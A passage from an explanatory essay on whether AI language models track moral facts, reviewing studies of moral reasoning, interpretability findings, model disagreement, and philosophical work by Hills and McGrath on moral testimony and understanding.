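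### Whether the reasons fit the choice

Researchers have therefore compared the reasons models give with the choices they make. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. They sorted the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to following universal principles (stage 6). About 86 per cent of the models' answers were at the top two stages, compared with about 20 per cent of answers from human adults. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which models learn the language of mature moral reasoning from training without the reasoning itself.

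The high stages alone don't show this. A student who has read a lot of moral philosophy would also talk about universal principles. Better evidence comes from what Kasat and colleagues call moral decoupling, where a model argues at a high stage but makes a choice typical of a lower one. They found this in some of the models, most in middle-sized ones such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, and least in large models specially trained in reasoning. But Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and different reasons can support the same choice. A man might refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison or because he thinks nobody may take another person's property, so it isn't clear that either stealing or refusing to steal belongs to a stage.

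In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 dilemmas, identified the type of argument each model used, and asked it the standard critical questions for that type. If a model argues that a lie will spare someone pain, for example, a critic can ask how likely that is and whether the lie will have other effects. A model that had only copied the surface of an argument should have trouble answering.

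The models' answers scored well above the minimum on every measure, and the models defended the reasoning they had done before reaching a verdict better than the justification they gave afterwards. This counts against the crudest version of the facsimile problem, in which a model produces a plausible first paragraph but has no further reasoning to support it. But each model's justification used a different type of argument from its reasoning in at least 20 per cent of dilemmas. The two AI models that judged the answers were also among the nine being tested. And a good defence can't by itself show where a verdict came from, because someone who is good at arguing can defend a verdict he reached for quite different reasons.

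### Looking inside

Researchers can look for the source of a verdict inside the network. A model represents each sentence it reads as a long list of numbers. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2022), in *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases of what is right and wrong to do*, studied these lists in BERT, an early Google model that had learned by predicting missing words. They found a direction in the space of possible lists along which phrases for actions people approve of tended to lie at one end and phrases for actions people condemn at the other. No one had trained BERT on moral labels. The result fits well with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that representations of harm and fairness form early in training.

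A pattern like this might exist without affecting what the model does. Researchers can test for an effect by switching off part of a network and seeing what changes. According to Kasat and colleagues, Schacht and Lanquillon did this in 2025 and identified groups of neurons specialised for different moral concerns. So at least some moral distinctions seem to be part of how models work, as the clocks were part of how Nanda's small network added. But Henselmans and colleagues think such methods can't yet confirm that a particular verdict rests on the considerations that matter morally.

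A model that predicts human writing needs to represent what people condemn, so finding such a representation is unsurprising and doesn't show that the model represents what is wrong. Researchers could partly distinguish the two by giving a model passages by writers with different values. If the same pattern inside the model marks whipping a slave as bad in an abolitionist's letter and as fine in a slaveholder's diary, it follows the writer's opinion. If it marks the whipping as bad in both, the model has something more like a view of its own, although it might have learned that view from the opinions of modern writers.

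### Which models researchers have tested

Many of these results come from models that are now old. Kilov and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated their second experiment with current ones. The studies by Libert, Henselmans, and Zhu and Lazar cover models from the first half of 2026, but developers have since released much stronger ones. GPT-4.1 was harder to distract than the small models, so newer models may well do better on the same tests. But the wording of a scenario could still reverse the verdict of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was a strong model.

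Greater capability may not make models agree with each other. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday dilemmas that Benedict Brady put to leading models. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 per cent of requests that would have broken a moral duty, such as a duty to be honest. Grok 4.2 carried out requests that the other models refused, with little reflection on whether they were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach the most when told to think in terms of duties or consequences.

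These models probably learned from much of the same human writing. Their differences seem to come largely from what their developers did afterwards. Anthropic, for example, says it wants Claude to have stricter standards of honesty than most people. When two models give conflicting verdicts on the same request, at most one is right, unless morality is relative in some way. If one is right but its developer could easily have trained it to give the other verdict, it is right partly by luck.

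### Knowing that and understanding why

Suppose a model's verdicts were right and stable, but it couldn't explain what made them right. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) describes a similar case in a person. Eleanor enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend who is normally trustworthy and reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

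If the friend knows that eating meat is wrong, Hills allows that Eleanor may now know it too. But she doesn't understand why it is wrong. For Hills, that would require being able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons for it, and do the same in similar cases. If someone asks Eleanor about eggs or leather, she can only go back to her friend. Hills thinks understanding matters because we want people to do the right thing for the right reasons.

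This supports Steiner's claim that a learner can take moral knowledge from a trustworthy source, since a model could know from reliable people's testimony that cruelty is wrong. But to become an abolitionist in the 1700s, Steiner's AI would need the abilities that Eleanor lacks. Menuge says that machines can't have insight into why something is true, but if Hills is right about what understanding involves, researchers can test for much of it.

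Sarah McGrath has asked why relying on someone's word seems so much stranger in ethics than elsewhere. It seems normal to believe that a bridge is unsafe only because an engineer said so, but odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because an expert said so, with no idea why. McGrath thinks this should puzzle moral realists, since if there are moral facts, some people presumably know them better than others. One partial explanation she considers is that we can't check moral experts independently. We can compare a weather forecaster's record with the weather, but we can compare a moral adviser's record only with moral judgments, usually our own.

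The same problem arises for anyone who wants to rely on an AI system for moral advice. People could check its verdicts on the questions where they are most confident, but they would need its advice on questions where they are less sure, and a system that does well on the easy questions may not do well on the hard ones. Evidence that the system understands would help, because someone who can explain the verdicts in easy cases and apply the explanation elsewhere is a better guide to hard cases than someone who has memorised the easy ones.

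The tests differ in how much they show about each of the two.

| Test | Newest models tested | What a good result is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Matching people's verdicts (ETHICS, Delphi) | Models of 2020 and 2021 | Knowing that an act is wrong, if the people were right |
| Ignoring irrelevant passages (Shaw and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | Stable verdicts, which knowledge needs but which could all be false |
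| Ignoring wording and responding to stakes (Libert and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stable verdicts, and a little of understanding why |
| Finding what matters among other details (Kilov and colleagues) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Part of understanding why |
| Listing considerations (Zhu and Lazar) | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Knowing which reasons people give |
| Answering critical questions (Henselmans and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Understanding why, or skill in argument |

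A model can learn reasons, as well as verdicts, just by being told them. Eleanor's friend could have told her that farm animals suffer, and she could repeat this when asked. Hills's account also has a more demanding requirement, which is applying a reason to a new case. Few of these tests check whether a model's verdict on a new case follows from the reason it gave for an old one. A researcher could ask a model why eating meat is wrong, and then describe meat grown from cells in a factory without any animals. If the model's reason was that animals suffer, its verdict should change, unless it can give another reason that still applies.

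### What evidence of tracking would look like

No single result could show that a model tracks moral facts, and someone who denies that there are any would explain every result in another way. For those who think that there are such facts, the following would be good evidence:

- The model's verdicts stay the same when researchers reword a case or add irrelevant details, and change when a fact that matters changes. Both halves are necessary, since a model that called everything wrong would pass the first.
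- Models trained separately, on writing from different countries and with different raters, reach the same verdicts. This would show that the verdicts don't depend on one developer's choices, though all the models could still share a mistake that nearly everyone makes.
- The model recognises kinds of cruelty or unfairness unlike any in its training data, from descriptions that contain no evaluative words.
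- When researchers alter the model's internal representation of a relevant fact, such as whether a patient agreed to an operation, its verdict changes accordingly, and that fact is also among the reasons the model gives.
- A model trained only on writing from before 1800, in which most authors accept slavery, concludes that slavery is wrong and can identify the false claims that people used to defend it, without also rejecting justified exceptions to its rules, such as the one for surgery.
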